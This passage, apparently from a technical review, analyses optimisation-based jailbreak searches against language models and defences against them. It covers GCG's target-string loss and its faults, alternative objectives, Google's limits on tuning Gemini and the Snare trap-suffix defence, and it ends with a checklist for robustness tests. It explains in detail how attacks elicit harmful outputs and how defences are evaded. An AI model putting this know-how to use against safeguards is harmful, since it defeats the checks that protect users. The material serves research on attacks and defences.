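Let $r(z)$ be 1 if the judge accepts the full response $z$, and 0 if it does not. The probability that candidate $x$ succeeds is then

$$q(x) = \sum_{z \,:\, r(z) = 1} P(z \mid x).$$

An ideal search would minimise $-\log q(x)$, which *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) calls the oracle objective. Nobody can compute it directly, because there are far too many acceptable responses to list. Most searches instead minimise the exact loss $L(x) = -\log P(y \mid x)$, where the target string $y$ is an opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The probability $P(y \mid x)$ is the total probability of all responses that start with $y$, whether or not the judge would accept them.

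To see how the two objectives come apart, let $s(x)$ be the chance of success when the response starts with $y$, and $u(x)$ the chance when it starts with anything else. Then

$$q(x) = P(y \mid x)\, s(x) + \bigl[1 - P(y \mid x)\bigr]\, u(x).$$

The exact loss depends only on $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose the request is for a pancake recipe, the target string is "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes", and the judge accepts only a recipe that would work. The table gives invented figures for three candidates.

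| Candidate | Probability of the opening | Success after the opening | Success after any other opening | Exact loss | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3.912 | 0.598 |

The exact loss ranks the candidates in the opposite order to the one the attacker wants. Candidate A usually elicits the opening sentence but rarely a recipe. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the objective is *misspecified*, because a text can achieve a low loss without eliciting a response that the judge would count as a success. A text that asks the model to repeat the opening sentence and stop would have a loss close to zero and would never succeed.

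Candidate C usually gets a good recipe, but the model introduces it with words other than the target, so the search would discard C. Zhu and colleagues call an objective with this fault *overconstrained*. Such an objective also makes the search harder, because it has to push the model towards a phrase the model would not otherwise produce.

Neither fault matters much when the target string is all the attacker wants. For the Scooby Doo question, a response that starts with "Great Dane" has already succeeded, so $s(x)$ is close to 1. The loss can still be high when the model is likely to give an equally good answer, such as "He is a Great Dane".

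### Eight hundred attempts labelled by hand

Zhu and colleagues measured both faults on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2). They ran GCG with the usual opening on 50 harmful requests, collected 800 responses and labelled them by hand. About 90% of the attempts failed on each model.

The failures fell into three kinds. Some responses were outright refusals. Others were incomplete, for example because the model gave the opening and then stopped or refused. The rest were unfaithful, meaning off the subject, vague or unrealistic. For example, a model asked for pancakes might describe felt pancakes for a doll's tea party.

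An automated judge that they built produced the following breakdown for searches that optimised 20 tokens after the request.

| Model | Successful | Refused | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The search succeeded at similar rates on Llama 2 and Gemma 2 but failed for different reasons. On Llama 2, it mostly failed to get past a refusal, and a lower loss could plausibly have helped. Gemma 2 almost never refused outright, but the attacks still rarely succeeded.

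Zhu and colleagues grouped the labelled attempts by final loss. Attempts with lower loss drew fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful responses, and more than 80% of attempts failed even at low loss.

They then supplied the opening themselves, without a search, and let the model continue. This is equivalent to a loss of zero, since the response is certain to start with the target string. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not significantly higher than with the search, so the opening alone was far from enough for a successful attack. The test isn't a perfect substitute for a successful search, because the rest of the response depends on the input as well as the opening, and an optimised text may change $s(x)$ for better or worse.

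The evidence for the second fault is thinner. Llama 3 tends to begin its answers with "Here" rather than "Sure", so Zhu and colleagues dropped "Sure" from the target string and ran the search again. The final losses fell. They report in the main text that success rates also rose, but in the plot's caption that they stayed the same or improved slightly. On the more cautious reading, the more natural opening made the search easier but left most of the misspecification in place.

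### Openings chosen to suit the model

Their alternative objective still scores openings, but selects them for each model and request using two measurements. The first is how often the model goes on to give an acceptable response once the opening is in place, which estimates $s(x)$ and addresses misspecification. The second is how probable the opening is before any search, which addresses overconstraint. These criteria conflict because a longer opening tends to make an acceptable response more likely but is itself less probable before the search.

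The objective can also accept any of several openings $y_1, \dots, y_k$, by minimising

$$-\log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(y_j \mid x).$$

Because the loss sums the openings' probabilities inside the logarithm, one likely opening is enough to make it low. If a candidate gives two openings probabilities of 0.4 and 0.0001, this loss is 0.92. Adding the two separate losses would give 10.1, almost all of it from an opening the attacker doesn't need.

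*AdvPrefix* reports two headline results for Llama 3 from different experiments. The rise from 16% to 70% in the main text is for searches that added 40 tokens to the request and could aim for any of four openings. The rise from 14% to 80% in the abstract is for searches that wrote the entire 40-token input and aimed for one opening.

With the usual opening, the second search had a lower success rate than the first, even though it had more freedom because it could write the whole input. On Llama 3, direct refusals fell from 37% to 16%, but incomplete responses rose from 22% to 36% and unfaithful ones from 25% to 34%.

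Llama 3 also showed the largest improvement. When the search generated the whole input, the success rate rose from 42% to 73% on Llama 2, from 47% to 59% on Llama 3.1, and from 7% to 51% on Gemma 2.

Lengthening the optimised text from 20 to 40 tokens tests what a stronger search can achieve. Zhu and colleagues found that longer texts generally reached a lower final loss under both objectives. The table shows how the success rate changed.

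| Model | Usual opening, 20 tokens | Usual opening, 40 tokens | Selected opening, 20 tokens | Selected opening, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.0% | 26.1% | 24.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 | 12.8% | 16.4% | 54.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 16.8% | 16.5% | 45.0% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 11.2% | 9.5% | 42.0% | 51.0% |

With the usual opening, the lower loss greatly increased the attack's success rate only on Llama 2, where most failures had been direct refusals. The success rate hardly changed on the other three models. With the selected openings, the longer texts succeeded more often on all four models.

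These comparisons are somewhat biased toward the new objective, because the same automated judge chose the openings and scored the results. Zhu and colleagues repeated the whole-input comparison with three judges from other groups. The new objective did better under all three, but the baseline's score on Llama 3 ranged from 14% to 38% depending on the judge, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction.

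The kinds of failure explain why the judges disagree. None of the three marked a direct refusal as successful, but they often accepted incomplete and unfaithful responses. On Gemma 2, where those responses were common, a true success rate of about 10% could appear as nearly 40%. Because a low loss tends to produce such responses, a weak judge hides misspecification and makes the loss look like a better predictor than it is.

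### Low loss and success in two other studies

Two other studies from 2024 compared loss with success directly. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 texts every 25 steps (about 1,000 in all), and measured each text's attack success rate. The text with the lowest loss was not the most successful, either over the whole run or among the 50 from the last step. The last-step result held under two different judges.

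This result is weaker than it sounds. As in the normal model, almost any imperfect score would miss the best of 1,000 candidates, even if the candidate it ranked highest was much better than average. A correlation between loss and success, or the regret of the lowest-loss text, would have been more informative.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to what they call token shift. GCG's loss is an average over the tokens of the opening, so, like the averaged score in Google's tests, it can be low even when one token, here the first, is very improbable. Consider two candidates for a seven-token opening. One gives the first token a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.99, for an average loss of 0.667. The other gives every token 0.51, for an average loss of 0.673, so it ranks slightly worse.

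Which candidate is better depends on the decoding method. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, each candidate produces the full opening about 0.9% of the time. If it always takes the most probable token, as in many of these experiments, the second candidate produces the opening every time, because a token with a probability above one half is always the most probable. The first candidate almost certainly fails at the first word, where the other tokens share 99% of the probability.

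Token shift is a weakness of the average loss, but the pilot experiment didn't test for it because it plotted only the overall loss. Token shift also can't explain the failures that Zhu and colleagues found after the opening had appeared. As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose giving the first few tokens more weight and adding a penalty for the probability of common refusal phrases, on the reasoning that refusals vary less than compliant answers do.

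*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) plots the loss of many attempts on Vicuna-13B and marks which ones succeeded. Attempts with a high loss generally failed. At low loss, successes and failures were mixed, and a significant share of the attempts with a loss below 0.3 failed.

Xie and colleagues summarise the plot with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a better score than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. For the target loss it was 0.82. This is respectable, but some of it comes from easy comparisons with high-loss failures, which a search no longer has to make near its end.

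They compared the loss with a score of their own, the reward gap. It uses two fixed answers to the same request, a harmless one $y^+$ and a harmful one $y^-$, and two models, the one under attack and a reference model, ideally the same model before its safety training:

$$\Delta(x) = \log \frac{P(y^+ \mid x)}{P(y^- \mid x)} - \log \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The first term measures how strongly the attacked model favors the harmless answer, and the second subtracts how strongly the reference model favors it. The difference, or gap, is roughly the effect of safety training on this input. A negative gap means the attacked model favors the harmful answer more than the reference model does. The gap predicted attack success with an AUROC of 0.97, and attempts with a negative gap almost always succeeded.

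That figure needs some caution because Xie and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases, so incomplete and unfaithful responses could have counted as successes. Some of the attempts also came from a search that minimised the reward gap itself, so the texts compared weren't a neutral set.

The gap is also a less general predictor of success than results from one model suggest. On Llama 2, 4.8% of single attempts succeeded even though the gap stayed above zero for every attempt. When Xie and colleagues removed the reference model and scored only the contrast between the harmful and the harmless answer, success on Llama 2 fell to zero. They attribute this to the search pushing the harmless answer's probability down without limit. Shi and colleagues at Google similarly found that a contrast between the target string and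 a refusal failed to guide the search.

### A good guide early and a poor one late

The formula for $q(x)$ explains why the same loss can work well at the start of a search and badly at the end. Suppose that the model refuses unless it gives the target opening, so that $u(x)$ is close to zero. Then

$$-\log q(x) = L(x) - \log s(x).$$

The exact loss differs from the oracle objective by $\log s(x)$, an offset of the kind discussed earlier. If $s(x)$ lies between 0.05 and 0.5 for every text the search might visit, this offset varies by at most $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

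Early in the search, 2.3 is small compared with the changes in loss. At a loss of 20, the opening has a probability of about two in a billion. Reducing the loss from 20 to 5 multiplies the chance of success by at least 300,000, even if $s(x)$ moves in the worst possible direction.

Near the end of the search, changes in $s(x)$ can matter more than further reductions in the loss. Raising the probability of the opening from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.59 and can multiply the probability of success by at most 1.8 if $s(x)$ stays the same. If the change also lowers $s(x)$ from 0.5 to 0.05, the probability of success falls by more than four-fifths. The loss falls by the same amount in both cases. It can't fall below zero, so once it is near zero, any substantial further gain has to come from raising $s(x)$.

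The search may also favour texts with a low $s(x)$. Some texts make the opening likely by leading the model to quote a phrase or play a part, rather than to answer the request. If such texts are easier to find, a search that keeps lowering the loss will find them. Zhu and colleagues call this "objective hacking", which means satisfying the letter of an objective while missing its purpose.

### Success without the target opening

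Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, found that the loss could guide a search even on a model that never gave the target opening. They searched over readable prompts instead of individual tokens. One language model wrote a batch of prompts, and the method used the loss only to rank them. A second model explained in words why the prompts with a lower loss might be better, and a third used that explanation to revise the instructions for the next batch.

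One test of the method used a version of Llama 3 with extra training against attacks. The loss stayed high throughout, and successful responses did not begin with the target string. Some began with a refusal and then complied. The method still succeeded on 44% of 50 tasks, compared with 2% for GCG. On average, successful attempts had a lower loss than failed ones, both at the start and at the end. A prompt that makes the target opening more likely presumably makes other compliant answers more likely too, so the loss can rank prompts correctly even when it is high enough to suggest that all of them will fail.

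A test by Sabbaghi and colleagues supports this. When they reversed the order of the prompts, so that the second model had to explain why the worse ones were better, the success rate fell, which means the loss-based ordering carried real information. They also compared their method with PAIR, an earlier one in which a language model revises its prompts after reading the target's responses, without using the loss. Over 15 rounds against Llama 2, 11% of PAIR's successes came after the third round, compared with 37% for the loss-guided method. The two methods differ in several other ways, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

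Sabbaghi and colleagues also attacked commercial models whose losses they could not see, using prompts from a search on an open model. In one test, they submitted a single prompt that had worked on the open model or had the lowest loss there. In another, they submitted every prompt from the search, up to 240 for each task, and judged the commercial model's responses. With Llama 2 as the open model, submitting every prompt instead of one raised the success rate from 34% to 94% on GPT-4o and from 12% to 62% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

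Much of this rise must come from having 240 attempts instead of one. A comparison with a single prompt drawn at random from the 240 would have shown whether selecting by loss helped. On o1-preview, the rate fell from 10% to 6%, or from five successes to three on 50 tasks. The selection can't have caused this fall, since the larger set includes the single prompt, but random variation in the model's responses could explain it.

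### Changing the loss and changing the target

By 2026, researchers had proposed many replacements for the standard loss, each with its own evidence. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested several of them under equal conditions on Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2025. They kept the search method fixed, changed one component at a time and ran each version 45 times. They then added each optimised text to 100 requests not used in the search and averaged a judge's scores for the responses.

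Replacing the loss or adding to it brought no consistent gain. The alternatives measured quite different things:

- by how much the target tokens beat their closest rivals
- how much attention the model paid to the optimised text
- how far the model's internal state pointed in a direction associated with refusal

The first two scored slightly below the standard loss and the third slightly above. Another version stopped counting a target token once its probability passed 60%, so that the search could focus on the less likely tokens. This should reduce token shift, but the version did worse than the standard loss in this test and about one and a half times as well when each search optimised one text for ten requests at once.

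Changing the target string had a larger effect. When Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the stock opening with the start of an answer from a copy of Gemma 3 that no longer refused, the median score rose by more than half. This result, on a newer model, agrees with Zhu and colleagues that the choice of target string was a bigger problem than the use of a log-probability. But the test doesn't show how much each of the stock opening's two faults mattered, because the new opening was both more natural for the model and committed more clearly to doing the task.

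The outcome measure was also demanding, because it tested whether a text optimised for one request worked on others. A loss that helped with a single request might show no benefit there. Success did not always come from the search. A handwritten prompt layout from earlier work scored 72% with a row of exclamation marks in place of an optimised text, and optimisation added at most about 6 points. A high success rate for the complete attack would therefore have been little evidence about the loss.

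In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of 14 search methods, those that reached a lower loss also had more successful attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But this doesn't show that, of two low-loss texts from the same search, the one with the lower loss is more likely to succeed. Each method's rank comes from an average over 180 runs, and the methods ranged from HotFlip, which barely lowers the loss, to PAL. Averages over such different methods mostly reflect the early stage, where a high loss means failure.

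In the same study, a method's loss had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how closely the model's actual responses matched the target string, and 0.90 with attack success. This hints that loss predicts a match to the target slightly better than it predicts success, but with only 14 methods, the difference could be chance.

### Scoring the whole range of answers

A more direct remedy is to estimate $q(x)$ by sampling many responses from the model and judging each one. Such objectives are distributional because they score everything the model might say instead of one string. They avoid both faults, except when the judge errs.

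Estimating success rates from sampled responses takes a lot of computation and gives little signal at the start of a search. If a text succeeds once in 1,000 responses, a sample of 25 will contain no success 97.5% of the time, making it indistinguishable from a text that never succeeds. Even for two promising texts with success rates of 40% and 50%, samples of 25 would put them in the right order only about three times in four. A judge may also need hundreds of tokens of each response to assess it, while the target logprob needs only a single pass over a short opening. Zhu and colleagues kept to openings for this reason.

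Reinforcement learning offers a way to get a gradient from such samples, even though a judge's verdict has no gradient of its own. Differentiating $q(x)$ with respect to the input's embeddings gives

$$\nabla q(x) = \sum_z r(z)\, \nabla P(z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, r(z)\, \nabla \log P(z \mid x) \,\bigr],$$

where the average runs over the model's own responses. The second step uses $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$. This identity is the basis of REINFORCE, a standard method for training models by trial and error, and Geisler and colleagues built an attack objective on it in 2025.

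Every term in the average is the gradient of an ordinary target logprob, but the target strings are sampled from the model, and the judge decides which ones count as successes. The search is therefore not tied to an opening the model would never produce, or rewarded for one that does not lead to a successful response. But if no sampled response succeeds, the estimated gradient is zero, and the search needs some other score to get started.

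### What a better surrogate cannot repair

A searcher without access to the exact loss faces both errors at once. Let $S$ be a reported training loss with offset $K(x)$. If $u(x)$ is again close to zero, then

$$S(x) = -\log q(x) + \log s(x) + K(x).$$

Removing $K(x)$ would make the surrogate equal to the exact loss for every candidate, but $\log s(x)$ would remain. For the pancake request, the surrogate would still choose candidate A, which succeeds 9.5% of the time, over candidate B, which succeeds 55% of the time. More computation doesn't help either, because a search that minimises the wrong quantity more thoroughly can end with fewer successes, as happened with the longer texts on Gemma 2.

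The damage is smaller if the final text is chosen by judging real outputs instead of by loss. Twenty responses from each candidate would contain on average about 2 successes for A and 11 for B, which is enough to choose correctly almost every time. Labunets and colleagues used this kind of check on the 45 texts from each of their searches. Zhu and colleagues instead returned the text with the lowest loss, so their success rates show the full effect of misspecification.

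A final check like this one can't find a text that the search never tried. Judging a few outputs during the search would help, though more rounds would mean more outputs to judge.

A search that keeps whichever text a judge scores best will also favour texts whose responses the judge wrongly accepts, for the same reason that the lowest surrogate score is usually too optimistic. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore read every response their judge accepted before counting it as a success.

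## Defences that make the score less useful to an attacker

To guide a search with a surrogate score, an attacker must be able to read the score. The score must describe the model under attack and apply to a single input, and inputs with low scores must be more likely to succeed. A defender can try to break any of these conditions.

| Condition | How a defence can break it | Example |
|---|---|---|
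| The searcher can read a score | Withhold the score | Services that return few log-probabilities or none |
| The score describes the attacked model | Make every measurement change the model | Google's minimum learning rate for tuning Gemini |
| The score belongs to one input | Report only averages over several inputs | Google's minimum batch size |
| A low score makes success more likely | Train the model so that useless texts score well | Snare |

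The first three defences leave the model unchanged, so any attack text that worked before still works. Snare retrains the model, mainly to change which text a search ends on.

Providers began by withholding scores. Labunets and colleagues write that several providers had already cut back the log-probabilities they return, leaving too few values to guide a search. But Shi and colleagues at Google assume that an attacker may be able to estimate a model's loss even when the provider hides it, because there are often indirect ways to do so. An attacker who sees only the output text can still score it, for example by its edit distance from the target. Withholding one score therefore tends to make the attacker rely on a worse one.

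### Google's limits on tuning Gemini

Labunets and colleagues disclosed their attack to Google on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google set minimum values for two settings of the tuning service, the learning rate and the batch size. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and its minimum was high enough to rule out tiny changes. The batch size is the number of examples processed in one step, and Google set a minimum for it so that attackers "can no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs".

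A minimum learning rate is meant to stop an attacker from using the reported loss to measure the original model. If each step changes the weights noticeably, the reported losses increasingly come from a model that has learned from the attacker's examples.

With a minimum batch size, the service reports the average loss over several inputs instead of the loss on each one. Suppose four candidates for the Scooby Doo question have exact losses of 0.290, 0.335, 0.410 and 0.520. The service would report 0.389 regardless of which candidate had the lowest loss, so a greedy search could not use this average to choose among the four.

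Labunets and colleagues report the new limits but no attack results under them. In their test with random scores, described earlier, the success rate was only about 21 percentage points lower on each model, which is a rough estimate of the most that such limits could have achieved. The limits also applied only briefly, because Google retired the last tunable model on the Gemini API in May 2025.

Labunets and colleagues doubt that restricting the settings is a general solution, because it also makes the service less useful to ordinary developers. Suitable learning rates differ with the size of the dataset, and small ones often make training more stable. Averaged losses also make it harder for a developer to spot a single bad example. The provider can't restrict only attackers, because their training jobs look like anybody else's. Tuning services are expensive to run, so a provider has good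 reason not to drive customers away.

Scanning the training data for malicious content is another option, but it works poorly against prompt injections. An instruction to give a wrong summary of a document contains nothing obviously forbidden, and only someone who knows the application can tell that it is harmful.

Reporting the loss less precisely might harm developers less. Rounding it to whole numbers would hardly have affected the developer whose loss fell from 229 to 65, but candidates that differ by a few hundredths would usually have received the same score. Rounding would probably hinder a search less at its start, when candidates can differ by whole units, than near its end. Labunets and colleagues did not test rounding.

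OpenAI also began enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025. Labunets and colleagues had not yet prepared a report for the company, and they don't know why it made the change. They compared the limits of four tuning services in April 2025 and found that they differed widely, though they could not recheck Vertex AI's. The comparison is now 18 months old, so it is a poor guide to what these services allow today.

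### A loss with false minima

*Snare* (February 2026) describes a defence that leaves the score readable but makes it misleading. It targets attackers who search for a suffix, a short text added to the end of a request. The defender chooses 100 "trap" suffixes made of tokens that are rare in ordinary text, then trains a small set of extra weights that change how the model responds to those suffixes.

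The training adds several terms to the usual language-modelling loss. One makes a trap score better than neighbouring texts, so that a greedy search tends to settle there. Another term acts on the gradient. If $G(v)$ is the gradient's estimate of the effect of inserting token $v$, with lower values better for the attacker, the training aims for

$$G(v^*) + \delta \le \min_{v \neq v^*} G(v),$$

where $v^*$ is a trap token and $\delta$ is a fixed margin. A third term teaches the model to answer a request that contains a trap with something harmless that isn't a refusal. Some searches stop as soon as the refusal phrases disappear, so they stop there with nothing useful.

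The gradient term is less effective against GCG than it might seem, because GCG does not use the ranking of candidates within its shortlist. The term can put a trap on the shortlist, but the search will keep the trap only if its exact loss is also low.

Trap tokens are rare, so finding one in a prompt also suggests that a search produced the prompt. The detector flags any prompt that contains at least one trap token.

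*Snare* reports that the defence cut the attack success rate from 0.53 to 0.01 across five searches and three open models. This rate counts an attack only if it succeeds and escapes the detector. The paper's counts make it possible to separate these two conditions, assuming each search made 300 attempts, one for each of 100 harmful requests on each of the three models.

| Search | Success without the defence | Success with the defence | Successes that the detector flagged |
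|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35% | 3% | 4 of 9 |
| Probe sampling | 30% | 2% | 1 of 5 |
| AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm | 46% | 1% | 3 of 4 |
| JSAA, a random search | 85% | 5% | 10 of 15 |
| Transfer, which relaxes the standard objective | 69% | 30% | 91 of 91 |
| All five | 53% | 8% | 109 of 124 |

The defence reduced real successes to about 8%, and the detector accounts for the rest of the improvement, from 8% to 1%. The detector flagged 88% of the successful attacks overall, but only 18 of the 33 that came from searches other than Transfer.

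*Snare* claims to match the strongest guard models, which are separate language models that screen prompts or responses. In the same tests, the best guard models let through at most 1% of attacks, so the claim holds only if flagged attacks count as stopped. That is reasonable if the provider blocks flagged prompts before the model answers. The check takes only about 0.0002 seconds.

False alarms matter when a detector blocks prompts. The researchers measured how often trap tokens appear in ordinary texts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. At least a tenth of the texts contained one of Vicuna's trap tokens, so the detector would have flagged them. For the other two models, the share rounds to zero. The paper's "false positive rate" is instead how often an attacker wrongly believes that an attack has worked.

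That rate is very high for AutoDAN, which stops when it no longer detects a refusal. With the defence in place, all the responses that AutoDAN classified as successes on two of the models were harmless, and so were 96% of those on the third. A tester who counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success would therefore have concluded that the defence had failed.

The defence was much weaker against a search with a different objective. Transfer, which drops some of the constraints that the standard target imposes on the response, produced 91 of the 124 successes. All 91 contained a trap token, so its search still reached the traps. Probe sampling had the lowest share of flagged successes. The researchers suggest that its draft model, which has no traps, filters out some trapped candidates, but five successes are too few to tell.

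### Tests by an attacker who knows the traps

The adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it, were much narrower, using GCG on one model. In one test, the search avoided some or all of the trap tokens and failed on all 25 requests. In another, the search ran for up to 4,000 steps. The average loss fell from 1.19 after 1,000 steps to 0.95 after 4,000, but no attack succeeded.

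These zero success rates are weaker evidence for the defence than they appear. Without the defence, GCG succeeded on only four of 25 requests (16%). A search with a true success rate of 11% would fail on all 25 about one time in twenty. *Snare* also reports no adaptive test with Transfer, the search that succeeded most often.

The tests don't show which part of the training stopped GCG. GCG still failed when it avoided every trap token, which the researchers attribute to a more rugged loss around the remaining texts. But it also failed when they removed any one or two of the four added terms from the training. They didn't test a model given ordinary further training without traps, which would show whether the traps mattered or whether almost any retraining would have been enough.

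The defence uses about 16 megabytes of extra memory, according to the paper, and doesn't slow the model down. It lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.7 to 4.2 points. The defender needs access to the model's weights, and the method doesn't cover attacks that people write by hand or that rephrase the whole request.

### Hiding a flaw without removing it

The main objection to all these defences is that they can make a flaw harder to find without removing it. Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers. An attacker makes tiny changes to an image until the classifier mislabels it, usually by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Some defences made that gradient useless, an effect known as gradient masking.

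A classifier with two classes shows how little such a defence may change. Let $m$ be the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's. The classifier is right when $m$ is positive. Now multiply both scores by a constant $c$ before the softmax. The loss and its slope become

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-cm}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -\frac{c}{1 + e^{cm}}.$$

For $m = 1$, the magnitude of the slope is 0.27 when $c = 1$. When $c = 1000$, it is about 10⁻⁴³¹, which a computer stores as zero, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to move in. But multiplying by $c$ doesn't change the sign of $m$, so the classifier gives every image the same label as before, and the same tiny changes still fool it.

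In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that most of the recently published image-classifier defences they examined depended on effects of this kind, and they broke them with attacks that did not rely on the damaged gradient. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a similar result for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They adapted their attacks to each of a dozen recent defences and defeated most of them, though many had looked nearly unbreakable in their original tests.

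Shi and colleagues draw the same lesson from testing Gemini. Many defences did well against a fixed set of attacks but failed when the attacks changed slightly. Shi and colleagues also warn against mistaking a lack of ability for security. A model that follows instructions poorly may resist an injected instruction only because it can't carry it out.

A defence that spoils the score can make an auditor far too confident in a model. Suppose an auditor thinks it 90% likely that some short text breaks the model, and runs a search that would find such a text, if one exists, 90% of the time. If the search fails, the auditor should lower that probability to 47%. If a defence has spoiled the score so that the search would succeed only 10% of the time, a failure should lower the probability only to 89%. An auditor who didn't know about the spoiled score would still lower it to 47%.

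### The value of a more expensive search

Defenders can reply that no complete fix exists. Shi and colleagues note that researchers can prove worst-case guarantees only for small models in toy settings, so most security measures make attacks harder and require more resources. A measure that makes an attack take a month instead of an afternoon may deter many attackers, even if it would not stop a determined one.

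How much this helps depends on the original cost and on how often the attacker can reuse the result. For their attacks on Gemini, Labunets and colleagues paid nothing for the training jobs and less than $10 for everything else, so a hundredfold increase would still have left the total below $1,000. Time was the larger obstacle, since each example took about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and 60 on 1.5 Flash.

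Shi and colleagues focus on injections that work across many conversations, because an attacker can build one with little effort and use it against many people. If a defence makes the search take ten times as much compute but the resulting text reaches a thousand users, the added compute per user is small. Texts that work on several models weaken the defence further, because the attacker can run the search on the least protected one.

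Hiding the score works better as one defence among several than on its own. Shi and colleagues recommend defences at every level, from the model's training to the application around it and the hardware that serves it. They tested the model directly, without the public product's additional safeguards, and gave two of their four attacks access to log-probabilities. Providers can always run such tests because they hold the weights. They can measure how weak the model is with the score exposed, and treat hiding the score as an additional obstacle.

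A provider that withholds log-probabilities or blurs training losses makes its model harder for independent testers to audit, as well as harder to attack. The provider may then be the only party able to tell whether attacks rarely succeed because the model is robust or because the score is useless for guiding the search.

### What a failed search can show

Tests on Gemini 1.5 illustrate how much the choice of search can matter. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google's report on the model described a genetic algorithm that used 15 million queries and internal access, yet extracted sensitive information at most 9% of the time. Their own search used 90 training jobs per example and succeeded 65.3% of the time on 1.5 Flash. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Google had a different goal and looked for texts that worked across many cases. But the low rate in Google's test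 did not show that the model resisted optimised injections in general.

A failed search is evidence of robustness only if the score could have guided it to a working text. A report on such a test should therefore include several checks:

1. Run the same search with random numbers in place of the score. If the success rate stays the same, the score gave no useful guidance.
2. Run it on the undefended model. A search that fails there too can't show that the defence works.
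3. Measure how success varies with the score on the defended model, especially among the best-scoring texts. A trap can lower the loss without making success any more likely.
4. Score some texts that are already known to work and compare them with the text the search found, as in the tests with planted triggers.
5. Try a different objective, and have people write attacks by hand. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe human attempts as a strong baseline, and they note that common benchmarks for defences still leave out newer losses and search methods.
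6. Let the attacker know about the defence, and show how the success rate changes with a larger budget.
7. Judge the final texts again on fresh responses, and report successful attacks separately from undetected ones.
8. Give the number of attempts. If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3% for 100 attempts.

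*Snare* includes the comparison with undefended models, several kinds of search and a test with larger budgets, but it has no random-score control. That control would help to explain GCG's 3% success rate against the defence. If random scores did equally well, the low rate would show that the score no longer guided GCG, but not how many suffixes still worked against the model.
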